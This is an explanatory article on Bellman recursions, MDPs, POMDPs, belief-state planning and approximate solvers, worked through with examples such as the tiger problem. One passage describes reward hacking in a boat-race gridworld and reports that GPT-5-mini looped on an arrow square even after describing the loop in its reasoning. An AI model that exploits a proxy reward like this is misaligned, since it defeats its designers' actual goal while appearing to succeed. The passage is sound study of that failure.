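# Planning with hidden state and an imperfect reward model: when value recursions remain sound

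## What a value recursion is and what it assumes

A value recursion is a method for planning a series of decisions by calculating the value of a situation as the reward available now plus the value of the situation that follows. This turns one long problem into many short ones. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed the general theory in the early 1950s under the name dynamic programming. Economists and engineers have used it ever since, and it underlies most of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards.

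A value recursion is exact under a few conditions. An agent that has learned its model of the world from data often meets none of them fully, and its plans can then go wrong in several ways. Telling these failures apart requires the details of the method, starting with the model it works on.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each move from one state to another, and a table of probabilities for where each action leads. "Markov" refers to the main assumption, which is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

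A policy is a rule that chooses actions based on what the agent has seen so far, and it may use the entire history. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. The return is random because chance affects which states the agent visits, so the planner tries to maximize its expected value. The value function gives this expected return for every starting state, under either a particular policy or the best one.

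### Working backwards

Take a factory machine that is good, worn or broken. Each period its manager chooses one of two actions.

| State | Action | Reward now | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 10 | Good or worn, even odds |
| Good | Service | 0 | Good |
| Worn | Run | 6 | Worn or broken, even odds |
| Worn | Service | 0 | Good |
| Broken | Leave | 0 | Broken |
| Broken | Repair | −4 | Good |

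Suppose two periods remain and γ is 0.9. The recursion starts with the last period. Nothing follows it, so the values with one period to go are just the immediate rewards: 10 for running a good machine, 6 for running a worn one, and 0 for leaving a broken one alone.

With two periods to go, running a good machine earns 10 immediately and leaves it good or worn with equal probability. The next period is then worth 8 on average, for a total of 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 17.2, while servicing the machine would yield only 9. Running a worn machine yields 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.7. Servicing it earns nothing now but provides a good machine next period, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Servicing is therefore slightly better here, although in the last period it gave up 6 for no later benefit. Repairing a broken machine yields −4 + 9 = 5, which is better than leaving it broken. The values with two periods to go are therefore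 17.2 for a good machine, 9 for a worn one and 5 for a broken one.

Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, presented the method as a way to avoid the classical approach of listing every policy, computing the return of each and keeping the best. Here there are 64 policies, because the manager picks one of two actions in each of three states in each of two periods. With ten periods there are more than a billion. Working backwards takes six comparisons for two periods and thirty for ten.

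The saving depends on Bellman's principle of optimality. Whatever the first state and first decisions were, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that results. Once the manager knows what a good machine is worth with one period left, how it came to be good does not matter.

### The Bellman equation and why repetition converges

When a problem has no final period, the values stop depending on how many periods remain. The backward step then becomes an equation with the same unknown function v on both sides:

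v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

In the Bellman optimality equation, s is the current state, a an action, s′ a possible next state, P the transition probability and r the reward. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over possible next states, under the best available action.

For γ below 1, Grand-Clément proves that the equation has exactly one solution and that choosing an action that attains the maximum in every state gives a policy that is optimal from every starting state. No policy that uses the history does better, so a fixed rule from states to actions is enough. The proof also shows that Bellman's wording is slightly too strong for a policy that is optimal from only one starting state, since it may choose bad actions in states it never reaches from there.

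A simple procedure called value iteration solves the equation, even though it looks circular. It starts with any table of values, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new table, and repeats. This works because each update brings different tables closer together. Suppose two tables differ by at most d in any state. For a given state and action, the immediate rewards are identical and cancel, leaving γ times an average of differences no larger than d. Each action's total therefore differs by at most γd between the two tables, and so does the best total. Since γ is less than 1, the update shrinks the distance between tables, which makes it a contraction. There can also be only one solution, because two solutions at distance d would have to satisfy d ≤ γd, which forces d to be zero.

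The machine shows the shrinkage in numbers. From a table of zeros, the first update gives 10, 6 and 0, and the second gives 17.2, 9 and 5, the figures already computed by hand. The largest change between those two tables is 7.2. One more round runs as follows:

- Good: run, for 10 + 0.9 × 13.1 = 21.79.
- Worn: service, for 0.9 × 17.2 = 15.48 (running would give 12.3).
- Broken: repair, for −4 + 0.9 × 17.2 = 11.48.

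The largest change is now 6.48, exactly 0.9 times the previous one. If the recursion continues indefinitely, the values converge to about 68.97, 62.07 and 58.07, and the policy is to run a good machine, service a worn one and repair a broken one.

Grand-Clément gives a stopping rule: once an update changes no entry of the table by more than ε(1 − γ), every entry is within ε of its true value. For the machine with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that takes at most 70 rounds. At γ = 0.99 the bound rises to 922, so planning further ahead takes more computation. Small errors in the table also grow when the agent acts on them. If the table is accurate to within ε, a policy that picks the best-looking action from it can fall short of the optimum by up to 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and 19.8 at γ = 0.99.

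### The assumptions

So far we have assumed that the manager can see the machine's state, knows every number in the table and can finish the arithmetic. The method makes five assumptions, and each can fail.

1. The state summarises everything in the past that bears on the future. A robot that sees a corridor but cannot tell which floor it is on lacks such a state, and has to plan with a belief, a probability distribution over the floors it might be on.
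2. The objective is an expected sum of per-step rewards. A pension fund that cares about its worst one-in-twenty outcome has a different objective.
3. The planner knows the reward, and the reward stays the same for the length of the plan. A household assistant that plans a week of meals on Monday and hears about a nut allergy on Wednesday has neither.
4. The planner knows the transition probabilities. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a test in which an agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and the bridge then shifts by one square.
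5. The calculation can finish. Twenty of the machines above, managed together, have about 3.5 billion joint states, and a full update takes work in proportion to the square of that number.

Designers often define rewards that violate the first condition in a way that is easy to miss. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that moves around an office floor and earns one point for bringing coffee to an office without breaking any decorations on the way. Stepping through the office door earns the point only if the agent has fetched coffee, so the reward cannot be a function of position alone. A value table over positions would hold one number for each corridor square, and the agent could not tell from that number whether to head for the coffee or the office.

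Adding memory fixes this. A reward machine has finitely many internal states, changes state when certain events occur, and determines the reward accordingly. For the coffee task it needs one state for "no coffee yet", one for "has coffee", and an end state that the agent reaches by delivering the coffee or by breaking something. The agent then plans over pairs of its own location and the machine's state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that every policy has the same expected discounted return in this enlarged MDP as in the original task, so the Bellman equation is exact again. The same method handles delayed rewards. In a mining example in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the agent finds gold or platinum but collects the reward only at the marketplace, and the machine keeps track of which metal the agent found.

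The repair has limits. Two memory states double the number of entries in the value table and can quadruple the computation in an update. A finite machine cannot handle a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has visited a square. Someone also has to know which events matter, and the agent has to detect them. If it cannot tell whether it is carrying coffee, the added state is hidden and the first condition fails again.

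A similar problem arises when the objective is not an expected sum. Suppose a borrower has two periods to collect 10 and cares only about reaching that total. In the second period he can take a sure 5 or toss a coin for 10 or nothing, two options with the same expected sum. If he already has 5 he should take the sure 5, and if he has nothing he should toss the coin. The options are the same in both cases, but the best action depends on how much he collected earlier, so a recursion over the current situation alone cannot find it. The recursion works if the state also includes the running total.

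*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows that, without a record of past reward, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only the expected return and a family of exponential utilities in problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. These utilities average an exponential function of the return. Past rewards multiply that function by the same positive factor for every action, so they don't affect which action is best. Dynamic programming cannot exactly optimise quantiles or the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes, a standard measure of financial risk. Tracking the whole distribution of returns does not make them exactly optimisable, but it lets a planner estimate them for a fixed policy, with an error that grows at most with the square of the number of steps. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional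 Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that dynamic programming can optimise any expected utility in the same setting if the state includes a record of past reward.

### Three questions about a plan

The word "sound" can cover three different properties of a computed plan:

- Is the recursion exact for its stated objective?
- Is the resulting policy good by the true reward, the one that defines success?
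- Can anyone carry out the computation?

The recursion is not exact if the state omits something important or the objective does not break into steps. If the reward or transition probabilities are wrong, the recursion is still exact, but for the wrong problem, and the resulting loss appears only when someone scores the policy by the true reward in the real environment. When the reward is a learned estimate, the possible size of that loss depends on where the estimate is wrong, so a low average error is only a limited guarantee. The size of the problem affects only the computation, unless the planner has to use an approximation to finish, which makes the result less exact.

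A plan can be exact and still useless if it maximizes the wrong reward. Leike and colleagues built small grid environments in which the agent receives a reward while a hidden score measures what the designers want. In their boat race, the boat moves around a ring of eight squares, four of them marked with clockwise arrows. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering an arrow square in the direction of the arrow adds 3. The designers want the boat to complete laps, and the hidden score is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of counter-clockwise ones.

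A boat that goes round the track enters an arrow square on every second step, so its rewards alternate between +2 and −1, starting with +2. A boat that repeatedly steps onto the first arrow and back off receives the same sequence, so the two boats have equal returns under any discount factor and planning horizon. Over an episode of 100 steps, each boat receives a total reward of 50, but the hidden score is 100 for the first boat and 0 for the second. A policy's regret is the best policy's true return minus its own, so the second boat's regret is 100.

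Every assumption on the list holds here for the stated reward. The boat's position is visible, the rules are fixed and known, and the value table for any given number of remaining steps has eight entries. The recursion finds the exact optimum instantly, but it gives the useless policy of going back and forth on an arrow square the same value as the intended laps. With a tie, the recursion could still happen to choose laps, but if one arrow square gave a reward of 4 instead of 3, going back and forth on that square would score 100 over the episode, against about 63 for laps, and the recursion would choose that instead of laps.

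A reward machine could close the loophole by rewarding the arrows only when the agent reaches them in order around the track. But the designer must already have thought of the loophole, and the recursion does not reveal it because it is computed without the hidden score.

Agents that learn fall into the same loop. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of the boat race with 50-step episodes and no description of the goal. GPT-5-mini settled into stepping on and off one arrow square, and continued even after describing the oscillation in its written reasoning. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, for a visible reward of 24.07 and a hidden score of 48.42. A perfect two-square loop would have earned a visible reward of 25 in the same time, by the arithmetic above. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, of up to 14 billion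 parameters, on the visible reward in the boat race and other grid environments. Training reliably raised that reward, but it did not improve the hidden score and could lower it. They attribute this to poor exploration, with the models locking into the first strategy that earned reward. That probably explains the training results, but better exploration would not reliably have helped in the boat race, because laps earn no more visible reward than the loop.

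## Hidden state: the tiger problem and planning over beliefs

The boat in the race always knew which square it was on, but many agents do not know what state they are in. A doctor, for example, sees symptoms but not the disease. The usual model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities of an MDP, but instead of seeing the state, the agent receives an observation after each action. The probability of each observation depends on the action and the resulting state.

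### Why the latest observation is not enough

The best-known small example is the tiger problem. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe an agent facing two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. The agent can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the two doors at random and the problem starts again.

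Suppose a planner treats the last sound the agent heard as the state and applies the ordinary Bellman recursion. Two agents have both just heard the tiger on the left. One also heard it on the left the time before, so it has good evidence and should open the right-hand door. The other heard it on the right the time before. Its two observations cancel out and its belief is back where it started, so it should listen again. The planner stores only one action for "heard left", so that action is wrong for one of the two agents. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) calls this state aliasing.

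The loss is large here. A fixed rule from the last sound to an action cannot wait for a second report that agrees with the first. If the rule is to open the right-hand door after hearing the tiger on the left, the agent opens it the first time it hears that, when the probability that the tiger is on the left is at most 0.85. The expected reward for opening the door is then at most 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Listening has a reward of −1, so the best rule of this kind is to listen forever and never collect a prize. Kaelbling and colleagues note that choosing actions partly at random can improve such rules somewhat, but that acting really well requires memory.

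### The belief as the state

The agent could remember everything, but its history gets longer with every step and the number of possible histories multiplies. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, took up this problem, and the standard repair replaces the history with a belief over the hidden states, given everything the agent has observed and done. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

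b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

Here O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o if action a led to state s′. The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Repeating this update after every step is called Bayes filtering.

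In the tiger problem, the belief that the tiger is on the left starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.85 after one report of "left". A second "left" raises it to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. If the second report is "right" instead, the belief returns to 0.5. Two agents whose last report was the same can therefore have different beliefs, and a planner can give them different actions.

Listening does not move the tiger, so the transition part of the formula has no effect in that problem. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate its effect with a row of four squares. The third square from the west is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. If the agent cannot move in the resulting direction, it stays put. The agent starts with equal belief in the three ordinary squares. After it moves east and does not see the goal,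 its beliefs from west to east are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east, still without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, even though both observations fit all three ordinary squares equally well.

The belief contains everything in the past that matters for the future, as long as the agent computes it properly. Future rewards and observations depend on the past only through the current hidden state, and the next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation. The POMDP has thus become an MDP whose states are beliefs, known as the belief MDP. Its immediate reward is the average of the ordinary reward under the belief:

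ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s. The Bellman equation becomes:

V(b) = maxₐ [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

with b′ the belief that the filter produces from b, a and o. The average now runs over observations because the observation determines the next belief. The earlier argument for convergence still works. But there are infinitely many beliefs, even for two hidden states, so a planner cannot simply fill in a table.

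An agent that plans only for the most likely state treats a probability of 0.85 as certainty. It opens the right-hand door after one report, for an expected reward of −6.5. It also has no reason to listen, because it plans as if it knew where the tiger is.

### What listening is worth

The table shows what opening the right-hand door is worth at different beliefs.

| Reports so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
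|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| One "left" | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two "left" | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| Three "left" | 0.995 | 9.4 |

With one action remaining, opening a door is better than listening, which has a reward of −1, only if the probability that the tiger is behind the other door is above 0.9. An agent with no information therefore listens on its last step because listening has the smallest expected loss, and its value is −1.

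Values can be computed backwards from the last step, here without discounting. With two actions left and a belief of 0.5, listening moves the belief to 0.85 for one door or the other. Neither result justifies opening a door on the last step, so the agent listens twice and the value is −2. The first report has no value because it cannot change the agent's next action.

The same two actions are worth much more to an agent that already has a belief of 0.85. The next report agrees with the first with probability 0.745, and then opening the door is worth about 6.68. With probability 0.255 it disagrees, and the last step is worth −1. The last step is therefore worth 4.72 on average, which is 5.72 more than the −1 it would be worth if the agent had learned nothing. The report costs 1, so the value with two actions left is 4.72 − 1 = 3.72. An agent that starts from 0.5 with three actions left has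 a value of −1 + 3.72 = 2.72.

Listening has a reward of −1 in both states, with no added bonus for information. The gain comes from the order of operations in the Bellman equation, where the agent hears the report first and then takes the best action for its new belief. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a POMDP therefore needs no separate category of information-gathering actions. Most actions both change the world and inform the agent. For example, a robot that drives forward and crashes learns that it was in a dead end.

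The optimal first action also depends on the horizon. With two or three actions left, the optimal policy begins by listening at every belief, even when the agent is nearly sure where the tiger is. Opening a door immediately would reset the problem with too little time for another profitable round, so the agent might as well listen first and open a door at the end. With four actions left, a sufficiently confident agent opens a door immediately, because the three actions left after the reset are worth 2.72.

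Over an infinite horizon with discounting, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the optimal policy is to listen until one door has two more tiger reports than the other, then open the door with fewer reports. This takes about 2.7 listens on average and earns about 4 per round before discounting. If listening is only 65 per cent accurate, the agent has to wait for a lead of five reports. Opening the door is then worth 5.2, compared with only about 1.5 at a lead of four.

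### Alpha-vectors and the shape of the value function

*The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) showed that with finitely many decisions left, the optimal value is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief. Finitely many numbers can therefore describe the value at infinitely many beliefs. In a problem with two hidden states, the function's graph consists of straight segments whose slopes increase from left to right.

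Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left, and suppose one action remains. Opening the right-hand door has an expected return of 10p − 100(1 − p), a straight line in p that runs from −100 when the tiger is certainly on the right to 10 when it is certainly on the left. The line is fully described by the pair (10, −100), which is called an alpha-vector: a list of a fixed plan's expected returns, one for each hidden state. Opening the left-hand door has the alpha-vector (−100, 10), and listening has (−1, −1).

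Longer plans work the same way, even if they respond to observations. One such plan is to listen, then open the right-hand door if the sound comes from the left and otherwise listen again. This plan is worth −1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35 if the tiger is on the left, and −1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85 if the tiger is on the right. At a belief of 0.85, the weighted average is 3.72, the value already found by working backwards.

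Each complete plan of this kind, known as a policy tree, gives a straight line because its value is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief. The agent chooses the best plan for its current belief, so the optimal value function is the maximum of these lines at each point, which makes it piecewise linear and convex. With two actions left, the tiger problem has 27 policy trees, and Kaelbling and colleagues find that only five of them are ever best. A planner can discard the rest, although the number it must keep can still grow very quickly with the horizon.

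Convexity also explains why free information never hurts such an agent. From a belief of 0.5, listening leads to 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability, which average 0.5. On a convex curve, the average height at the two outer points is never below the height in the middle. With one action left, all three points lie on the flat line for listening, so the gain is zero. From 0.85, listening leads to 0.97 or 0.5, which lie on different lines, and the gain is the 5.72 calculated above.

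With an infinite horizon, the value function is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces. The value function for a long enough finite horizon approximates it to any desired accuracy.

### When the belief recursion is exact

If the filter uses the correct models, the belief reward equals the true expected reward, because the tiger is on the left in 97 per cent of the cases in which the agent assigns that a probability of 0.97. Kaelbling and colleagues give this answer to the objection that the belief reward seems to reward the agent for believing that it is in a good state. The recursion is exact for the original problem if the transition, observation and reward models and the starting belief are all correct.

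If any of these is wrong, the answer in the objection no longer holds. Suppose listening is 65 per cent accurate but the agent's model assumes 85 per cent. After two agreeing reports, the agent expects a reward of 6.7 from opening the apparently safe door, while the true average is about −14.7. Zolnouri and Cayci study beliefs computed from an inexact learned model, where such errors can accumulate from one update to the next.

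The belief must also cover everything the reward depends on, and a summary that predicts observations perfectly can fail to do this. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, examine agents that replace the hidden state with probabilities of future observations. In one example, an agent moves along a corridor and earns one reward for picking up a load at one end and another for dropping it at the other. It cannot see whether it is carrying a load. The load affects the reward but not what the agent sees, so predictions of future observations leave it out. A belief over the full hidden state keeps track of the load, because the transition model specifies that the agent picks up a load when it visits the loading end.

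### An unknown reward as part of the hidden state

The same method can handle some uncertainty about the reward itself. Suppose the reward function depends on a parameter θ that the agent does not know and that never changes. The designer adds θ to the hidden state, so that a state is now a pair (s, θ) whose second part stays the same after every action. The agent starts with a probability distribution over θ, called the prior, and the Bayes filter updates it along with everything else. The reward for a belief averages over both parts:

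ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s, θ) r(s, a, θ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of s and θ. The Bellman equation does not change.

Researchers call this the Bayes-adaptive construction. They developed it mainly for unknown transition probabilities, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives its Bellman equation for an agent that sees the state but not the parameters. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), most such work assumes the reward is known, but the model extends readily to unknown rewards. For example, if every action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with unknown probability, the belief can be a few running counts for each state and action.

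The resulting policy is optimal on average under the prior, but it can still give the worst possible return. For example, a courier robot leaves a parcel each day either at a customer's door or with a neighbour. The customer has a fixed preference, and the reward is 1 for following it and −1 for going against it. The prior probability that the customer prefers the door is 0.7, and γ is 0.9. If the robot never receives feedback, its best policy is to use the door every day, for an expected reward of 0.4 a day and an expected return of 4. The actual return is 10 if the customer prefers the door and −10, the worst possible, if the customer prefers the neighbour, which has probability 0.3 under the prior.

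If the robot observes each day's reward, it learns the preference from the first delivery, and its expected return rises to 0.4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4. The recursion also gives the value of asking the customer beforehand. An immediate answer would be worth 6 to the robot without this feedback but only 0.6 with it, because the first delivery would reveal the preference anyway.

An agent that acts optimally under its prior may never find the policy that is best for the true model, even when it could. Suppose a robot has ten days and knows that the door earns 0.6 a day. Using the neighbour either earns 1 every day, with probability 0.1, or always earns nothing. Trying the neighbour once and then choosing the better option has an expected return of 5.86, while always using the door gives 6. The optimal robot therefore never tries the neighbour, even when that would have earned 10. *Bayesian Reinforcement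 Learning* describes a learning algorithm with the same limitation. It comes close to the Bayesian optimum on all but a limited number of steps, but in some MDPs it may never find the best policy for the true model.

### Which observations reveal the reward

Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each value of θ by the probability of the new observation under that value. If the probability is the same for every value, the weights do not change. The agent can therefore learn θ only by taking actions that produce observations whose probabilities differ between values. To choose well in the end, it needs to distinguish only the values that call for different policies. The prior must also give the true value a positive probability, because evidence cannot raise a weight of zero.

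When the observations carry no evidence about θ, the planner can replace the unknown reward with its average under the prior and solve the problem as if that average were the true reward. The robot without feedback does this when it plans with 0.4 for the door and −0.4 for the neighbour.

The model determines whether the agent's rewards count as observations. Baisero and Amato point out that a standard POMDP generally does not let the agent see its rewards or use them to infer the hidden state. The reward ranks behaviour, and it may be available during training but not when the agent is in use. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that rewards can help identify the hidden state. They included rewards in the belief update and reported improvements in speed and solution quality on several standard problems.

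The designer can do this by including the reward in the observation o, with no other change to the filter. This would make no difference in the tiger problem, because the tiger moves just as the reward reveals where it was. For the courier, it raises the expected return from 4 to 9.4, so the designer has to establish whether the reward signal will be available in use before trusting either figure. A customer's rating is weaker evidence than the reward, since the customer may be polite or careless. If the designer uses ratings, the observation model has to include how they depend on θ and any influence the robot has on them.

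## The cost of exact belief planning and what approximate planners guarantee

With correct models, the belief recursion gives an optimal policy for a POMDP, but that policy can be hard to compute. The tiger problem is easy because it has only two hidden states and few plans worth keeping. In general, exact planning is far harder with a hidden state than with a visible one, so practical planners approximate, at some loss of return.

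### How exact plans multiply

The tiger problem has three actions and two observations. A one-step plan is a single action, so there are 3 of them. A two-step plan consists of a first action and a one-step plan for each observation, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If there are n plans for one horizon, there are 3n² for a horizon one step longer.

| Steps | Possible plans |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 |
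| 3 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 |
| 5 | about 618 trillion |

*POMDP solution methods* (Braziunas, 2003) gives the general formula for the number of plans with |A| actions, |O| observations and H steps, which is |A| raised to the power (|O|^H − 1)/(|O| − 1). The exponent is the number of points at which a plan must specify an action, and with two observations it roughly doubles with every extra step. Each plan has its own alpha-vector, so exact backups without pruning can produce this many vectors.

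Pruning removes every vector that is not the best at any belief. For each vector, the planner solves a small linear program to find a belief at which that vector beats all the others, and discards the vector if there is none. This loses no value, because a longer plan that used the discarded vector's plan could instead use another that is at least as good at the belief reached at that point. In the tiger problem, only five of the 27 two-step plans survive, so the next backup builds at most 3 × 5² = 75 candidates instead of 2,187. But pruning helps little when a large share of the plans are each best at some belief.

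### What the hardness results cover

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, compared planning with and without a visible state. With a visible state, known algorithms find an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With a hidden state and a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A planner can stay within that memory by exploring one history at a time, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. Because the problem is PSPACE-complete, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PSPACE, including all NP-complete problems. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that, even after unlimited computation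 beforehand, an agent with polynomial time and memory for its decisions probably could not follow an optimal policy in every problem.

Limiting the search to simpler policies makes planning easier, but it remains hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy with a short description is complete for NP^PP, a class that lies within PSPACE but is thought to be far beyond polynomial time. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012) report in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that finding the best fixed rule from the latest observation to an action is NP-complete. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even for an agent that has no observations or memory and draws each action from the same probability distribution.

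The proof starts with a network of points, some of them linked. Each action names a point, and the agent receives a penalty if it names the same point twice in a row or names two linked points in succession. The action distribution with the lowest average penalty spreads its choices over as many mutually unlinked points as possible. Finding that penalty therefore gives the size of the largest unlinked set, and deciding whether an unlinked set of a given size exists is a well-known NP-complete problem.

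Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) prove in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that, over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide for every problem whether some policy beats a given target, such as a 90 per cent chance of success. As Rintanen explains in *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, the proof builds on machines that read a string of letters and move between states at random. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether some string makes it accept with a probability above a given threshold. Planning for an agent that observes nothing poses the same problem, with actions in place of letters.

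The result covers discounted, undiscounted and average rewards, but it depends on policies with unlimited memory. Rintanen shows that for average rewards the question is decidable if the policy has a limited size or uses only the current observation, although the algorithm may take exponential time or longer.

### Why a discounted value can still be approximated

Discounting limits how much distant rewards can affect the value. Rewards in the tiger problem are at most 100 in magnitude, so with γ = 0.9, rewards after step H change the value by at most 1,000 × 0.9^H. This bound is less than 0.1 when H = 88, so a planner can find the optimal value to within 0.1 by solving the 88-step problem. Increasing H further makes the error as small as needed.

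This is consistent with the undecidability result. A precise enough estimate shows whether the optimal value is above or below the target, unless the two are equal. In that case the target always stays within the margin of error, so no estimate settles the comparison. Without discounting, late rewards count as much as early ones, and for some undiscounted objectives even approximating the optimum is undecidable.

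The approximation may still take far too long. In the tiger problem, six combinations of action and observation over 88 steps produce about 3 × 10⁶⁸ histories. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that for several types of POMDP no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the optimum. They assume that certain complexity classes differ, as most researchers believe. Their finite-horizon results concern problems whose horizon grows with problem size. If the discount factor, the range of rewards and the permitted error are all fixed, the required horizon is fixed too. The number of histories then grows polynomially with the number of action-observation combinations, but in the tiger problem the exponent is 88.

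### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical ideal agent that plans over every computable environment. Its prior gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can generate. The unknown program acts as part of the hidden state, much as the customer's preference did for the courier robot.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter's 2015 paper *On the Computability of AIXI* proves that AIXI is not even limit computable. Limit computability is a weak standard that requires only an algorithm whose successive outputs eventually settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. One difficulty is that two actions can have exactly equal values, in which case the action that looks best may keep changing as the estimates improve.

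A version that accepts any action within ε of the best avoids the problem, because it can keep its current choice until another looks clearly better. Leike and Hutter prove that this version is limit computable, even with an infinite horizon. It is still not a usable planner, because the agent would have to act without knowing whether its current choice was final.

### Point-based backups

An exact planner spends much of its effort on beliefs that the agent will never hold. Point-based value iteration, which Joelle Pineau, Geoff Gordon and Sebastian Thrun introduced in 2003, selects a finite set of beliefs and keeps one alpha-vector for each. To update the vector for a belief b, the planner does the following:

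1. For each action and observation, it applies the Bayes filter to find the next belief.
2. It picks the existing vector with the highest value at that next belief.
3. For each action, it combines the picked vectors with the immediate reward to form one new vector.
4. It keeps the new vector that has the highest value at b.

One example is the tiger problem with two actions left, no discounting, and beliefs of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. At 0.85, listening changes the belief to either 0.97, where opening the right-hand door is best, or 0.5, where listening again is best. The combined vector is (7.35, −16.85), which belongs to the plan worked out by hand in the previous section. Repeating these steps at the other two beliefs brings the total to three vectors, while exact pruning keeps five.

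The two missing vectors belong to plans for an agent that is nearly certain where the tiger is. When the agent is certain that the tiger is on the left, the exact value is 9 and the point-based value is 7.35. But the missing plan is better only when the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left exceeds 0.981. An agent that starts at 0.5 passes that threshold only after hearing three more reports for the left than for the right.

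The number of vectors never exceeds the number of chosen beliefs, so the amount of computation no longer explodes as the horizon grows. The estimated value never exceeds the true optimum, because each vector gives the value of a plan the agent could follow. Pineau and colleagues show that the estimate falls short by at most (R_max − R_min)δ/(1 − γ)², where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards and δ is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest chosen one. For the tiger problem at γ = 0.9, this bound is 11,000δ, so guaranteeing an error below 1 requires δ below 1/11,000. That is possible with two hidden states, but the number of beliefs needed for such close spacing can grow exponentially with the number of states.

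### QMDP and the value of information

QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in 1995, requires much less computation than exact belief planning. It solves the problem as if the state were visible, which gives a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting optimally with full information afterwards. At belief b, the agent takes the action with the highest average value, Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a). This calculation would be correct if all uncertainty about the state vanished after one step.

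In the tiger problem at γ = 0.9, an agent that could see the tiger would earn 10 at every step, for a return of 100. The Q-value is therefore 100 for opening the prize door, −100 + 90 = −10 for opening the tiger's door and −1 + 90 = 89 for listening. When QMDP averages these values over the belief, opening a door scores highest only if the agent is more than 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. The QMDP agent therefore listens until one door has two more reports than the other, which is also the optimal policy. But it listens only because QMDP assumes the tiger will be visible at the next step, and listening carries a small penalty in the meantime. QMDP gives the starting belief a value of 89, while its true value is about 8.5.

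In other problems, the same assumption leads to bad actions. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) tests a problem in which a hidden context has two possible values and rarely changes. Two actions each guess one of the values, earning 1 if right but revealing nothing. A third action, sensing, earns nothing and reports the context with some accuracy. With γ = 0.9, an agent that could see the context would have a return of 10. When QMDP has no information about the context, it therefore values sensing at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and guessing at 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. It never senses, and it earns 0.5 per step on average.

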